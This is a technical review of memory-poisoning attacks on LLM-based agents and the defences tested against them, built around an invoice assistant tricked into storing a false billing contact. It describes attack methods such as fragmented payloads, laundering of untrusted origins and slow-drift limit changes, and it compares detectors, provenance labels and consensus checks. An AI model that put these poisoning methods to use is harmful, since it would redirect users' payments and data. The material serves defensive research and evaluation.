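Some researchers argue that published attacks succeed so often because their test conditions are idealised. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object that Dong and colleagues tested MINJA, their query-only attack, with very little initial memory. Wang and colleagues object that earlier work treated writing as direct storage and ignored extraction and rewriting.

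Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues repeated MINJA on an agent that answers questions about health records and shares its memory among hospital staff. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. The attack used 50 versions of the misleading explanation, each followed by an ordinary question about the first patient.

When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. With six genuine records in memory, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

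The agent's search method helps explain such a large effect. The agent selected up to three records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The attacker's records contained a second patient's number that was not in the genuine question, so other records could match the question more closely than the attacker's did. Two relevant genuine records may therefore have mattered more than the total of six.

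This is good evidence that genuine entries on the same subject can defeat an attack, but the experiment used only one pair of patients and one final question. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives 6.67%, and the values in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its results table. Publishing the counts would remove the doubt.

The studies with larger memories don't support the stronger claim that a well-used memory is safe. Zang and colleagues adapted MINJA to work through outside content, and it succeeded in 48.2% of cases on average against stores with 1,000 harmless entries. PipePoison succeeded even more often. In *MemoryDojo*, about 50 earlier sessions unrelated to the later tasks reduced harm in all five systems but stopped it completely in only one.

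Rates measured on an empty store are therefore poor estimates of risk for an established assistant, but an assistant with a full store still needs testing. For the invoice assistant, the most important entry is the genuine billing contact. A realistic test needs that entry in memory, with its usual age and wording, because the false entry competes directly with it.

The choice of follow-up question can also exaggerate or hide the danger. In the trial by Pulipaka and colleagues, the end-to-end success rate for questions on unrelated topics was at most 1% for false memories about the conversation and 5% for those about actions, far below most of the rates on related topics. They also confirmed that an attacker can plant false memories in live chat products, but tested only the write stage there.

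All of these tests begin after the attacker has reached the agent. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to reach assistants in the field, using links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes an instruction intended to make the assistant remember the company or recommend it later. Microsoft saw attempts aimed at several assistants and reports that their effectiveness varies by platform and has changed over time, but it gives no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures. This route needs a separate test from the email one because the instruction arrives in the user's own message.

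### Attacks that develop slowly

A tester who stops after the first clean session may miss an attack that takes effect later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass checks of individual steps and became visible only in later interactions, the colleague writes in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation.

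Suppose the invoice assistant remembers that payments above €1,000 need a second approver. An attacker sends a series of messages, and each leads the assistant to raise the remembered limit by 10%. A check that compares each new value with the previous one, and allows changes of up to 10%, would accept every step. After ten steps, the limit would be

$$€1{,}000 \times 1.1^{10} \approx €2{,}594.$$

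Comparing the current value with the original would catch the change. So the tester should keep the copy of the store from before the first payload, and compare each later copy with both that copy and the one immediately before it.

The researchers also found that risk did not always rise steadily. An agent's behaviour could look worse at one stage and better at the next before the attack succeeded. A tester who sees suspicious behaviour fade should therefore run the sequence to its planned end. The tester should also continue when a filter spots the payload early, because stopping there would leave the delayed effect unmeasured.

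According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, the study appeared in IEEE Access, and its constructed set of attacks does not show how common such attacks are. The study's contribution to a test plan is the length of the observation period. Its 2,614 trajectories do not measure the chance that the invoice assistant will meet such an attack.

### Errors by LLM judges

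Large tests often rely on an LLM to judge whether a stored entry keeps the payload's meaning or whether a reply serves the attacker. Zang and colleagues checked their LLM judges against three experts, who labelled 800 records from four attacks by majority vote. The judges matched these labels 93% to 95% of the time. Some cases were unclear even to the experts, whose average Cohen's kappa was 0.71. This measure of agreement corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect.

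Agreement of about 94% is adequate for a high attack rate but can badly distort a low one. If a judge recognises a share $a$ of real successes and a share $b$ of real failures, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}} = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p).$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.94. A true rate of 70% would then appear as 67.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 2% would appear as 7.8%, and most of the reported attacks would be false alarms. With no successful attacks, the measured rate would still be 6%.

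An auditor can avoid much of this error by choosing outcomes that ordinary software can check, such as whether the mail log contains a message from the assistant to the test address. A judge is still useful for finding reworded payloads in memory, but people should label a sample of both its positive and negative decisions, because overall agreement doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

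*MemoryDojo* used the same model for the agent, the memory and the judge. A model that misses a reworded instruction in one role might also miss it in another, so it would be useful to check the judge against a second model or a sample of human judgments.

### Rates that share a name

The same term can describe different measurements. Anyone who compares products using published rates first has to find out what each study counted.

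| Source | Published name | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoryDojo* | Retrieval success | Searches that return the payload or part of it | All later sessions |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success | Later behaviour that reflects the payload | Successful writes |
| Zang and colleagues | Retrieval success | Searches whose top results include an entry derived from the attack, even if it lost its harmful meaning | All attack cases |
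| Dong and colleagues | Injection success | Attack questions for which the agent produces the false reasoning | All attack questions |

Results reported under the same attack name aren't necessarily comparable either. GhostWriter's descriptive payloads had a write success rate of about 98% in the trial by Torres and colleagues, but an adapted version averaged 41.8% in the comparison by Zang and colleagues. The two trials used different memory systems, models and ways of delivering the text.

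To make a result usable by others, the tester should publish the number of runs and later sessions, the counts behind each percentage, the memory's contents before the attack, the search limit, and the versions of the model and memory software. For the false billing contact, the tester might report that the assistant stored it in 12 of 20 runs, retrieved it in 60 of 200 later sessions, and wrote to the test address in 15 of them, with no such messages in the control runs.

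## Controlling what may be stored

The builder of the invoice assistant can first stop the false billing contact on Monday morning, before it is stored. Controls at this stage lower the write probability $w$, and a payload that is never stored cannot spread through merging or summarising. The controls apply to a message in roughly this order: a policy on what to save, separation of sources, inspection of each candidate entry, confirmation when entries conflict, and a record of origin that later rewriting must preserve.

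### A narrower write policy

According to Dash and colleagues, the simplest first line of defence is a precise policy on what an agent may store. For the invoice assistant, such a policy could allow storing only the clerk's own instructions and preferences. The assistant would then look up supplier details in the company's supplier register each time instead of remembering them.

The main evidence is that OpenClaw and HERMES stored different numbers of plausible facts, but the agents differ in more than their policies. OpenClaw's caution also gave little protection against commands conditional on the user saying "yes".

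A good policy names the permitted sources and kinds of information, because usefulness alone is a poor test. False information can look useful, such as a fake billing contact for a supplier that an invoice assistant deals with. Torres and colleagues tried an LLM judge that admitted an entry if it seemed likely to be useful later. It admitted about 97% of GhostWriter's descriptive payloads with GPT-5.4-mini, about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A-MAC, an existing method that also selects memories for usefulness, admitted 84% on average.

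A narrow policy also stops the assistant from remembering some useful information. If it may not save anything from the mail, the clerk has to tell it herself that the carrier has changed its collection day. The model may also misapply a policy that exists only as text in the system prompt. Developers can enforce part of the policy in code, for example by withholding the memory tool while the assistant reads mail.

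### Keeping the clerk's words apart from outside content

Dash and colleagues also recommend source isolation, which separates external content from the user's authenticated input when the agent decides what to save. In a simple version, one model call, which has no memory tool, reads the mail and returns a summary. Another call receives only the clerk's messages and decides what to save. Monday's notice could not trigger a memory write in this design, because the clerk asked only for a summary. The same separation during compaction would stop an attacker from making a claim look important by repeating it.

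If the clerk replies "save that address", the second call needs text from the email. Giving it the whole message would mean it is no longer separated from the email's contents. A builder can reduce the risk by passing on only the address the clerk referred to, along with its origin.

Labels in the prompt are a weaker form of separation. HERMES stored most of MPBench's payloads, even though those from email, Slack and the web were labeled as untrusted.

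### Four detectors on MPBench

If outside content can reach the store, the builder can inspect that content first. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on MPBench's payloads, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. In the table, "explicit" covers commands and repeated claims, and "plausible" covers false facts, false records of success and harmful steps in skills.

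| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit caught | Plausible caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
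| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM as its judge, performed best of the off-the-shelf defenses. Its overall rate depends on the mix of attacks, and about 60% of the test payloads were explicit. A better estimate of its rate against an attacker who sends only plausible facts is 42.50%.

Retraining helped little. PIGuard caught many more plausible payloads afterwards, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor caught fewer plausible payloads and raised more false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a plausible payload looks like legitimate content. One round of retraining doesn't rule out a better detector, but a detector given only the billing notice has nothing to compare the address with.

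Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with GhostWriter's payloads. PromptArmor, this time using GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the payloads worded as commands and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter caught none of either kind. These figures come from only 16 attack scenarios, but one of GhostWriter's examples is a changed email address, so 6% may be closer to the detection rate for the invoice assistant.

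### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for incoming mail

Attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 incoming items are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch

$$10 \times 0.6767 \approx 7$$

of them and miss about three. It would also flag

$$9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100$$

harmless items. Of roughly 107 flagged items, about 7, or 6%, would be attacks. The retrained PIGuard would catch about 5 and flag some 532 harmless items.

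Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged items. If the company receives 10,000 items a year and the clerk reviews the flagged ones, that means about two reviews a week, which is a small burden. If the software silently drops the flagged items instead, the company loses 100 legitimate items a year to stop 7 attacks.

The published false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the trial used 300 harmless items rather than all 2,997 in the benchmark. If so, PromptArmor's 1.00% represents three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

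Changing the detector's threshold only trades missed attacks for blocked legitimate actions, or the reverse. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had an LLM judge score memory entries for maliciousness and varied the score at which it blocked them. The attacks disguised the origin of their content, for instance by getting the agent to reword it. Across 81 attack episodes and 27 legitimate ones, the judge stopped every attack only when it also blocked every legitimate action. When it allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

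### GhostWriter's defences and their cost

An inspection can also take the source into account. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, has three policies of increasing strictness, and the least strict is the usefulness judge. In the middle policy, an LLM scores the candidate from 0 to 1 for origin $o$, trust $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$, and ordinary code combines the scores:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o).$$

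The code admits the entry if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$, where $V$ is meant to measure how dangerous the entry is. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so three kinds of content from such an email score as follows.

| Content of the email | Type score $t$ | Danger score $V$ | Danger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1.0 | 0.80 | Fails |
| Workflow | 0.7 | 0.56 | Passes |
| Contact information | 0.1 | 0.08 | Passes |

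The formula rates contact details as so harmless that the billing contact's danger score could not exceed 0.1, even if nobody knew where the contact came from. If the judge rated the contact essential but gave it zero trust, $U$ would be 0.6 and the policy would admit it.

Under the strictest policy, an LLM scores each entry against a seven-item checklist. One item is whether the content could redirect communications, enable unauthorised actions or leak information, and a bad score on it leads to rejection whatever the other scores are. If the entry passes, a second LLM checks for signs that the attacker manipulated the first. This policy should catch the false billing contact, but it may also reject a genuine change of contact, since that redirects communications too.

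The middle policy still admitted 70% to 84% of descriptive payloads with Gemini, depending on the memory system, and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini. The strictest policy admitted 15% on average across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Torres and colleagues then added a screen that rechecks entries at retrieval. With the screen and the strictest policy together, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded end to end, except with Llama, where the average was 20%.

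The measured loss of usefulness was usually small. The researchers tested recall and tool use on a simulated working week with changed deadlines and meetings. With A-MEM as the memory system, the F1 score for answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models when they used the screen or the strictest policy. Llama lost a growing number of useful memories even under the least strict policy, because it rejected legitimate entries as well as malicious ones.

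These results are encouraging for builders who can afford a capable model as judge, but they are probably optimistic. The attacker didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. The test also lasted only five days, so it provides little evidence about the harm of losing a genuine supplier update that someone needs six months later.

### Entries that do harm only together

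All of these filters judge one candidate record at a time. That is often enough to stop a directly harmful record, but it is not enough to stop the harmless-looking records that Gao, Xia and colleagues found do harm only when combined with other records or after a trigger.

An attacker could split the billing notice into three messages. The first says that the supplier has moved its invoicing to a shared service centre. The second, apparently from the service centre, gives an address for general questions. The third says that the supplier now wants billing questions to go to whoever handles its invoices. None of them states that the billing contact has changed, but an assistant that retrieves all three will probably write to the attacker's address.

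A builder can reduce this risk by showing the judge each candidate alongside the most similar stored entries. This makes every inspection longer and fails if the related fragments use different words. Checking every combination is impractical, since a store of 1,000 entries already has 499,500 pairs. Gao, Xia and colleagues conclude that defences must continue after an entry is written. They tested three kinds of memory with text payloads and left access control and adaptive summarising to later work.

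### Holding a conflict for confirmation

When a new entry contradicts an old one, the software can keep the old value in use and hold the new one until a person decides. This suits the invoice case because the store already contains a contact that has worked for two years. The clerk phones the supplier on the number on file and learns that nothing has changed.

AM-Sentry gives conflicts much less weight. The four minor items on its strictest checklist together make up 40% of the final score, and contradiction is one of them, so a complete contradiction lowers the score by at most 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. For values that determine where money or messages go, a rule in code that always holds conflicting entries is safer than a small deduction.

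The clerk's approval has to refer to the exact change. In MPBench and in the attack on Gemini, a user's "yes" to a harmless question was enough to authorise a write. Louck's design for approving actions avoids this by tying the approval to the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time, so the approval no longer applies if anything changes afterwards. A confirmation screen for memory could apply this principle by showing the old address, the new address and the message that supplied the new one.

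Confirmation takes little time if it covers only a few kinds of fact. If a fifth of a company's 200 suppliers change their billing contact each year, confirming those changes takes 40 calls. If the assistant instead asks the clerk to confirm every change to every entry, the clerk will soon approve changes without reading them.

The control does nothing when there is no earlier entry, as with a new supplier. It can also miss a conflict when the new entry uses a different label. For example, software that compares only entries with identical labels would store a new "invoice contact" without checking it against the existing "billing contact". ShadowMerge exploits this kind of mismatch.

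### Signed records of where entries came from

Recording the provenance of each entry lets later checks treat a supplier's claim differently from the clerk's own words. Lin and colleagues list five requirements for governing memory, including visible provenance and explicit authorisation of writes. Labelling only the original entry isn't enough, because the assistant may retrieve it, summarise it and save the summary as its own work.

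*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records this chain. Each entry contains its writer's identity, fingerprints of its source and of the surrounding context, a trust level and a list of the entries it was derived from. The writer signs the entry with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a change. The software also adds each entry to a log from which nobody can delete a line unnoticed.

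A valid signature identifies who wrote an entry but doesn't guarantee that its content is true. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures used alone blocked entries from a writer without a registered key, but not malicious content that had entered through a legitimate path or that the agent had summarised and signed itself.

MemLineage therefore passes trust levels from old entries to new ones. The levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. For a new entry $c$ with parents $p$, the rule is

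$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_p\ \mathbb{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \text{trust}(p),$$

where $w(p,c)$ estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry and $\tau$ is a threshold. The new entry takes the level of its least trusted parent, ignoring parents whose influence does not exceed the threshold. A gate then refuses sensitive actions that rest on untrusted entries, while the agent can still use those entries to answer questions.

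Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of links connects an untrusted entry to a later one, and every link is above the threshold, the later entry is untrusted too. The rule passes the untrusted level across one such link, and the proof repeats this step along the chain. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the software estimates influence.

Suppose an LLM judge estimates the influence at each rewriting, and its estimates become less certain each time. The first rewriting has a weight of 0.9, and each later one has 70% of the previous weight. The table applies three thresholds to this example, which follows one of the paper's test schedules.

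| Rewriting | Weight | Label survives at $\tau = 0.10$ | At $\tau = 0.30$ | At $\tau = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

A higher threshold is less safe because the software ignores more links. A builder who tested only one rewriting might choose a threshold of 0.50 and lose the label after three rewritings.

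By default, MemLineage trusts an entry when none of its links is strong enough. Ouyang and Hou show that an attack succeeds if the agent saves a note without recording its parent, or if the external parent's weight is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30. Their strict settings close these gaps by counting every link with a positive weight, lowering the threshold for repeated summaries, and refusing sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. The last setting also blocked one of four harmless test workflows, in which the user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

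Builders can give every entry in the context a weight of 1 instead of estimating its influence. An untrusted label then survives any number of rewritings, but if the context contains even one external email, everything the assistant saves at that moment is also labeled untrusted.

Most of the paper's results come from a scripted test without a live model, in which MemLineage stopped all three attacks. These results show that the rule works as designed but don't measure how often it would fail in use. In a small trial with live models, an untrusted document led GPT-5.3-Codex to make a harmful tool call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with the defence could be as high as 16%.

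### Origin labels that summaries and repetition cannot raise

Louck argues that an attacker can erase information's untrusted origin in three ways, which he calls laundering. In the invoice case, the assistant might rewrite the notice as its own note, a trusted lookup tool might return an address that came from the notice, or several planted messages might seem to confirm the address by repeating it.

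TMA-NM uses a monitor outside the model to label each entry when the agent writes it. The label depends on the channel the content came through, not on its text. Content from an untrusted source may not authorise any consequential action, such as a payment or a message that sends data out. The agent's own notes may inform such actions, and content from the user or a trusted tool may authorise them. Anything derived from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one, so a trusted tool's output is labelled untrusted if the tool received untrusted input.

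A value from an untrusted source can lead to a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves that exact action. Repeated emails don't count as support, and neither does text claiming that the finance department has verified the value.

Louck defines a defence $D$ as malleable if laundering can raise the authority it assigns to some entry $x$:

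$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x).$$

Here $\tau$ stands for any sequence of the three kinds of laundering, not for a threshold as in MemLineage. He described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, and used a program to examine every state that a small model could reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two supporting sources. Within it, he established three results:

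- Any defence that decides from content, or from derivation links that rewriting can remove, allows a forbidden action.
- Without a label attached at the time of writing, a forbidden action is possible.
- With TMA-NM's rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

Louck also checked that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. His argument that this holds for any number of entries and sessions is partly by hand, so there is not yet a full machine-checked proof of it. All the results depend on the monitor labeling origins correctly. If an attacker controls a channel that the monitor trusts, the monitor labels the false address as trusted.

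The table gives results for eight models. The "content score" row represents defences that judge text, and the "derivation links" row represents MemLineage's approach. Corroborated actions are supported by two trusted sources.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Corroborated actions allowed | Uncorroborated actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
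| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM's zeros follow largely from its design, because the benchmark gives the monitor correct labels and the rules forbid exactly the actions the attacks need. The test confirms that the software applies the rules, but it doesn't measure how often a company would mislabel a source.

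The 47% for derivation links comes from Louck's own version of the approach, in which summarising removes the link and the software then treats the entry as trusted. It therefore doesn't contradict Ouyang and Hou, who stopped a summarised payload and acknowledge the same weakness when a link is missing. Louck also tried a stricter version that refuses entries of unclear origin. It stopped every attack that used summarising, but 74% of those that used a trusted tool still succeeded, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

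Labels can survive in a memory system that rewrites its entries if the software stores the labels separately. Louck connected his monitor to Mem0 and stored the labels in a separate record. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The assistant completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way.

The main drawback is that users have to confirm some actions themselves. When Louck removed the rule that lets two trusted sources support a value, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. A small company may have only its supplier register as a trusted source, so the clerk would have to approve every action based on a contact that arrived by email. Louck doesn't measure how often two independent sources exist in practice.

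Sources that look independent may share an upstream system. In a test where the attacker controlled two such sources, a monitor that only counted sources let 67% of attacks through, while one that recognised the shared system let none through. When the two compromised sources were truly independent, 67% of attacks got past both monitors.

TMA-NM also does not block ordinary answers. If the clerk asks for the supplier's billing contact, the assistant may still give her the attacker's address, marked with its origin, and she may write to it herself.

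*PerMIT* (2026), a later system with a machine-checked guarantee, hides untrusted values from the model until someone releases them, then checks the exact value when the agent calls a sensitive tool. It scored higher than an undefended agent on its measure of answer quality with four of seven models, but about ten points lower with GPT-5.4. The comparison covers the whole system, including a different way of reading stored text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. The time people spend on confirmations is unmeasured here too.

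### Whether memory poisoning needs defences of its own

Dash and colleagues argue that a prompt injection usually contains a command that a detector can find in the text, whereas a plausible fact can be recognised as harmful only by comparing it with what the agent is allowed to store and do. Lin and colleagues add that existing defences mostly work within one session or one search, while a poisoned memory acts across sessions.

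The opposing view is that memory poisoning is delayed prompt injection. Both arrive through the same emails and web pages and exploit a model's failure to separate instructions from data. Unit 42 attributed its Bedrock attack to the general problem of prompt injection. PromptArmor caught most explicit payloads in MPBench without adaptation, which suggests that the two problems at least partly overlap.

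The detector trial doesn't settle the dispute, because it compares commands with plausible claims, not immediate attacks with delayed ones. The false billing notice is hard to detect because it's a false statement, whether or not the agent stores it. A detector would miss it just as easily if the assistant wrote to the attacker on Monday morning.

Because of the delay, an entry's origin also gets lost between sessions. Louck tested a defence modelled on CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track where data came from within a single session. It let through 84% of direct attacks, the same as with no defence, because it treated everything in memory as clean. The test's design made this failure inevitable, but the result shows the need for origin labels that last as long as the entries do. With those labels, builders can reuse much of their existing defence against prompt injection. They also need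 a way to check plausible claims, which injection detectors were not designed to do.

### How the advice from Microsoft and AWS compares

Vendors recommend several of these controls. Microsoft published guidance in June 2026 on how it protects memory in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Secure agent memory and state*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets out five levels of maturity. The table shows how their main measures apply to the billing notice.

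| Measure | Recommended by | Likely effect on the billing notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifiers on writes | Microsoft | Probably miss it, because it contains no command |
| Check that an explicit memory write matches the user's intent | Microsoft | Could stop it, since the clerk asked only for a summary |
| Checks of type, length and format | AWS, level 2 | Pass it, because the address is well formed |
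| Check that a statement has support in its source | AWS, level 3 | Pass it, because the email really does give that address |
| Cryptographic integrity check on every read | AWS, level 4 | Pass it, because nobody altered the entry after the assistant saved it |
| One validation process for all write paths | AWS, level 4 | Closes ways around the checks but doesn't improve them |

A company could therefore reach AWS's fourth level and still store the false contact. The integrity check helps against an intruder who edits the database, and the support check helps against facts that a model invents. AWS also warns about tool outputs and consolidation that bypass validation, which fits the attacks on summaries and merging. But the maturity levels do not include an origin label that limits what an entry may do.

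Microsoft's approach is closer to the research on this point. Its first principle is to establish the user's intent and the content's origin before saving anything, and its second is to enforce boundaries outside the model. However, it presents these principles as the direction of its work, not as finished features. Copilot's intent check covers explicit writes, so builders who rely on automatic extraction can't assume the same protection. Neither company publishes detection or false-alarm rates for these measures, so customers have to test them with plausible false facts as well as commands.

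## Limiting what a retrieved memory can cause

The write-stage controls might miss Monday's notice, or the company might add them only after the assistant has saved the false billing contact. When the clerk then asks about the mismatched invoice, the software can still run three checks before any money moves. A permission check determines whether the request may use a stored entry. An agreement check compares the selected entries with each other. An action check determines whether the resulting tool call may run.

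### Whether the request may use the entry

The permission check begins with an entry's ownership and can also cover its history. *MutMem* (2026) describes a memory system that verifies each entry before disclosing it. The system checks the signature, the certificates behind it, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the stored text still matches what the writer signed. The read fails if any of these checks fails.

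Like the integrity check that AWS recommends, this stops an intruder who edits the database, but it doesn't stop the false billing contact. Permission to use a memory can also depend on the purpose. Lin and colleagues warn that when an agent moves a private entry into shared memory, another agent may gain access to evidence collected for a different task. A builder could let the assistant use an address from an outside email to answer questions but not to fill in a recipient.

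### Ranking entries by trust

The software can rank an entry from a less trusted source lower instead of refusing it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's own company releases.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer is hidden in about 50 chat sessions. For each question, an LLM wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary words, for example that a user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. These 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the store. They reused the wording of the questions but contained no instructions, and nobody tuned them against the search.

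Aegis's content screening refused none of the 360. With an LLM classifier switched on, the same screening caught 83.2% of a set of indirect prompt injections, so it isn't simply a weak detector. In that configuration, its false-alarm rate on harmless text containing suspicious words was 3.5%. The abstract instead pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which was measured without the classifier. Like Dash and colleagues, Karunanidhi concludes that the weakness is judging the text alone.

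That left the ranking. Aegis scores an entry by its similarity to the query, $s$, and its trust level, $\tau$, along with some smaller terms:

$$\text{score} = w_s\, s + w_t\, \tau + \dots$$

The trust level was 0.7 for the genuine conversations and 0 for untrusted content. Ignoring the smaller terms, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

$$\frac{0.7\, w_t}{w_s}.$$

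With the weights that Aegis shipped ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), this margin is 0.175. The false exchanges had an advantage of 0.32, so the penalty was too small to offset it. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

| Contents of the store | Trust weight | Correct answers | False entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations only | Not applicable | 85.0% | 0% |
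| With 360 false exchanges | None | 30.0% | 100% |
| With 360 false exchanges | 0.15 | 31.7% | 87% |
| With 360 false exchanges | 0.35 | 47.5% | 2% |
| False exchanges, plus harmless untrusted entries that answer nothing | None | 31.7% | 100% |
| False exchanges, plus harmless untrusted entries that answer nothing | 0.35 | 70.0% | 0% |
| No false exchanges, but the true answers come from an untrusted source | None | 85.8% | Not applicable |
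| No false exchanges, but the true answers come from an untrusted source | 0.35 | 4.2% | Not applicable |

The 70.0% makes the defence look better than it is, because the stronger weight also removed untrusted entries that were only a distraction. The last row shows that when the true answer came from an untrusted source, the defence kept it from the model on all 120 questions. The assistant usually said that it didn't know, which is better than a wrong answer, but an attacker could suppress correct information by getting it labelled as untrusted.

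Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works. The margin must be larger than 0.32 to overcome an advantage of 0.32, but then every trusted entry within 0.32 of a true but untrusted one will outrank it. A store full of related conversations always contains such entries. The experiment tried only two settings and one embedding model, so this conclusion comes mostly from the arithmetic. It may not hold where similarities vary more widely.

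In the invoice case, the genuine contact had a similarity of 0.80 and the false one 0.78. With the shipped weights, the genuine contact scores 0.585 and the false one 0.468, so even the small penalty puts the genuine contact first. But a true change of address that arrived by email would also rank below the old address, and the clerk's messages would keep going to an abandoned mailbox.

Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of the retrieved text that untrusted entries can fill, though nobody has built or tested this for Aegis. A cap of one entry in five would stop false entries from displacing the genuine contact, but the model would still have to choose between the genuine address and a false one.

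### Whether the selected entries agree

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for disagreement among retrieved entries. It compares what each one leads the model to conclude, since a harmful entry can look harmless on its own. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. The software retrieves several related entries, and the model reasons from each entry $m_i$ separately. This produces one reasoning path $\rho_i$ per entry.
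2. The software gives each path a divergence score, $d_i = D(\rho_i, \mathcal{P})$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all the paths.
3. It removes entries whose paths deviate from the consensus.
4. It turns each deviating path into a "lesson", stores the lessons separately and uses them to correct later decisions.

*PerMIT* tests its own implementation of A-MemGuard against the Trojan Hippo attack, in which a planted email makes the assistant send out private data weeks later. It also tests an LLM auditor that judges each retrieved entry separately. The table gives attack success rates for memory made of searchable conversation chunks and omits two models on which the attack never worked.

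| Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | LLM auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60% | 55% | 0% |

A-MemGuard made a clear difference on only one of the five models. The researchers describe 20 cases per setting, so a gap of five percentage points is probably a single attack. The version tested was a reimplementation, and Wei and colleagues' own code might do better. The auditor's good results come from payloads that contain an instruction to send mail, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle a plausible billing contact.

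Consensus can also fail because the majority can be wrong. Karamchandani and colleagues, who propose a competing defence, say that A-MemGuard works against a few planted entries but fails when an attacker fills the store with forged entries that agree with each other. The outcome for the invoice assistant would depend on which entries the search returned.

| Entries returned | Likely result of the agreement check |
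|---|---|
| Four that support the genuine contact, one false | The software removes the false contact |
| One genuine, one false | No majority |
| One genuine, three false | The software removes the genuine contact |
| One false | Nothing to compare |

When the false entries are the majority, A-MemGuard would treat the genuine contact as the anomaly and store a lesson against it. The defence would then add to the poisoned memory, so the harm can outlast the session. The attacker may not need to send more messages to reach a majority, because the assistant's own note about its exchange with the attacker is already a second false entry, and a summary of both would be a third.

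A builder can reduce this risk by counting origins instead of entries. If provenance labels show that three false entries came from the same email, they count as one vote. That produces a tie, so the software can show the clerk both addresses instead of choosing one.

A search that returns only one entry needs its own rule. In an adaptation of A-MemGuard, Pan and colleagues recorded these searches as having bypassed the check, so that nobody would mistake them for safe ones. They did the same when the software could not interpret the model's comparison. An auditor should count these bypasses, because a low number of detections may only mean that the check seldom ran.

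### Tracking untrusted data into an action

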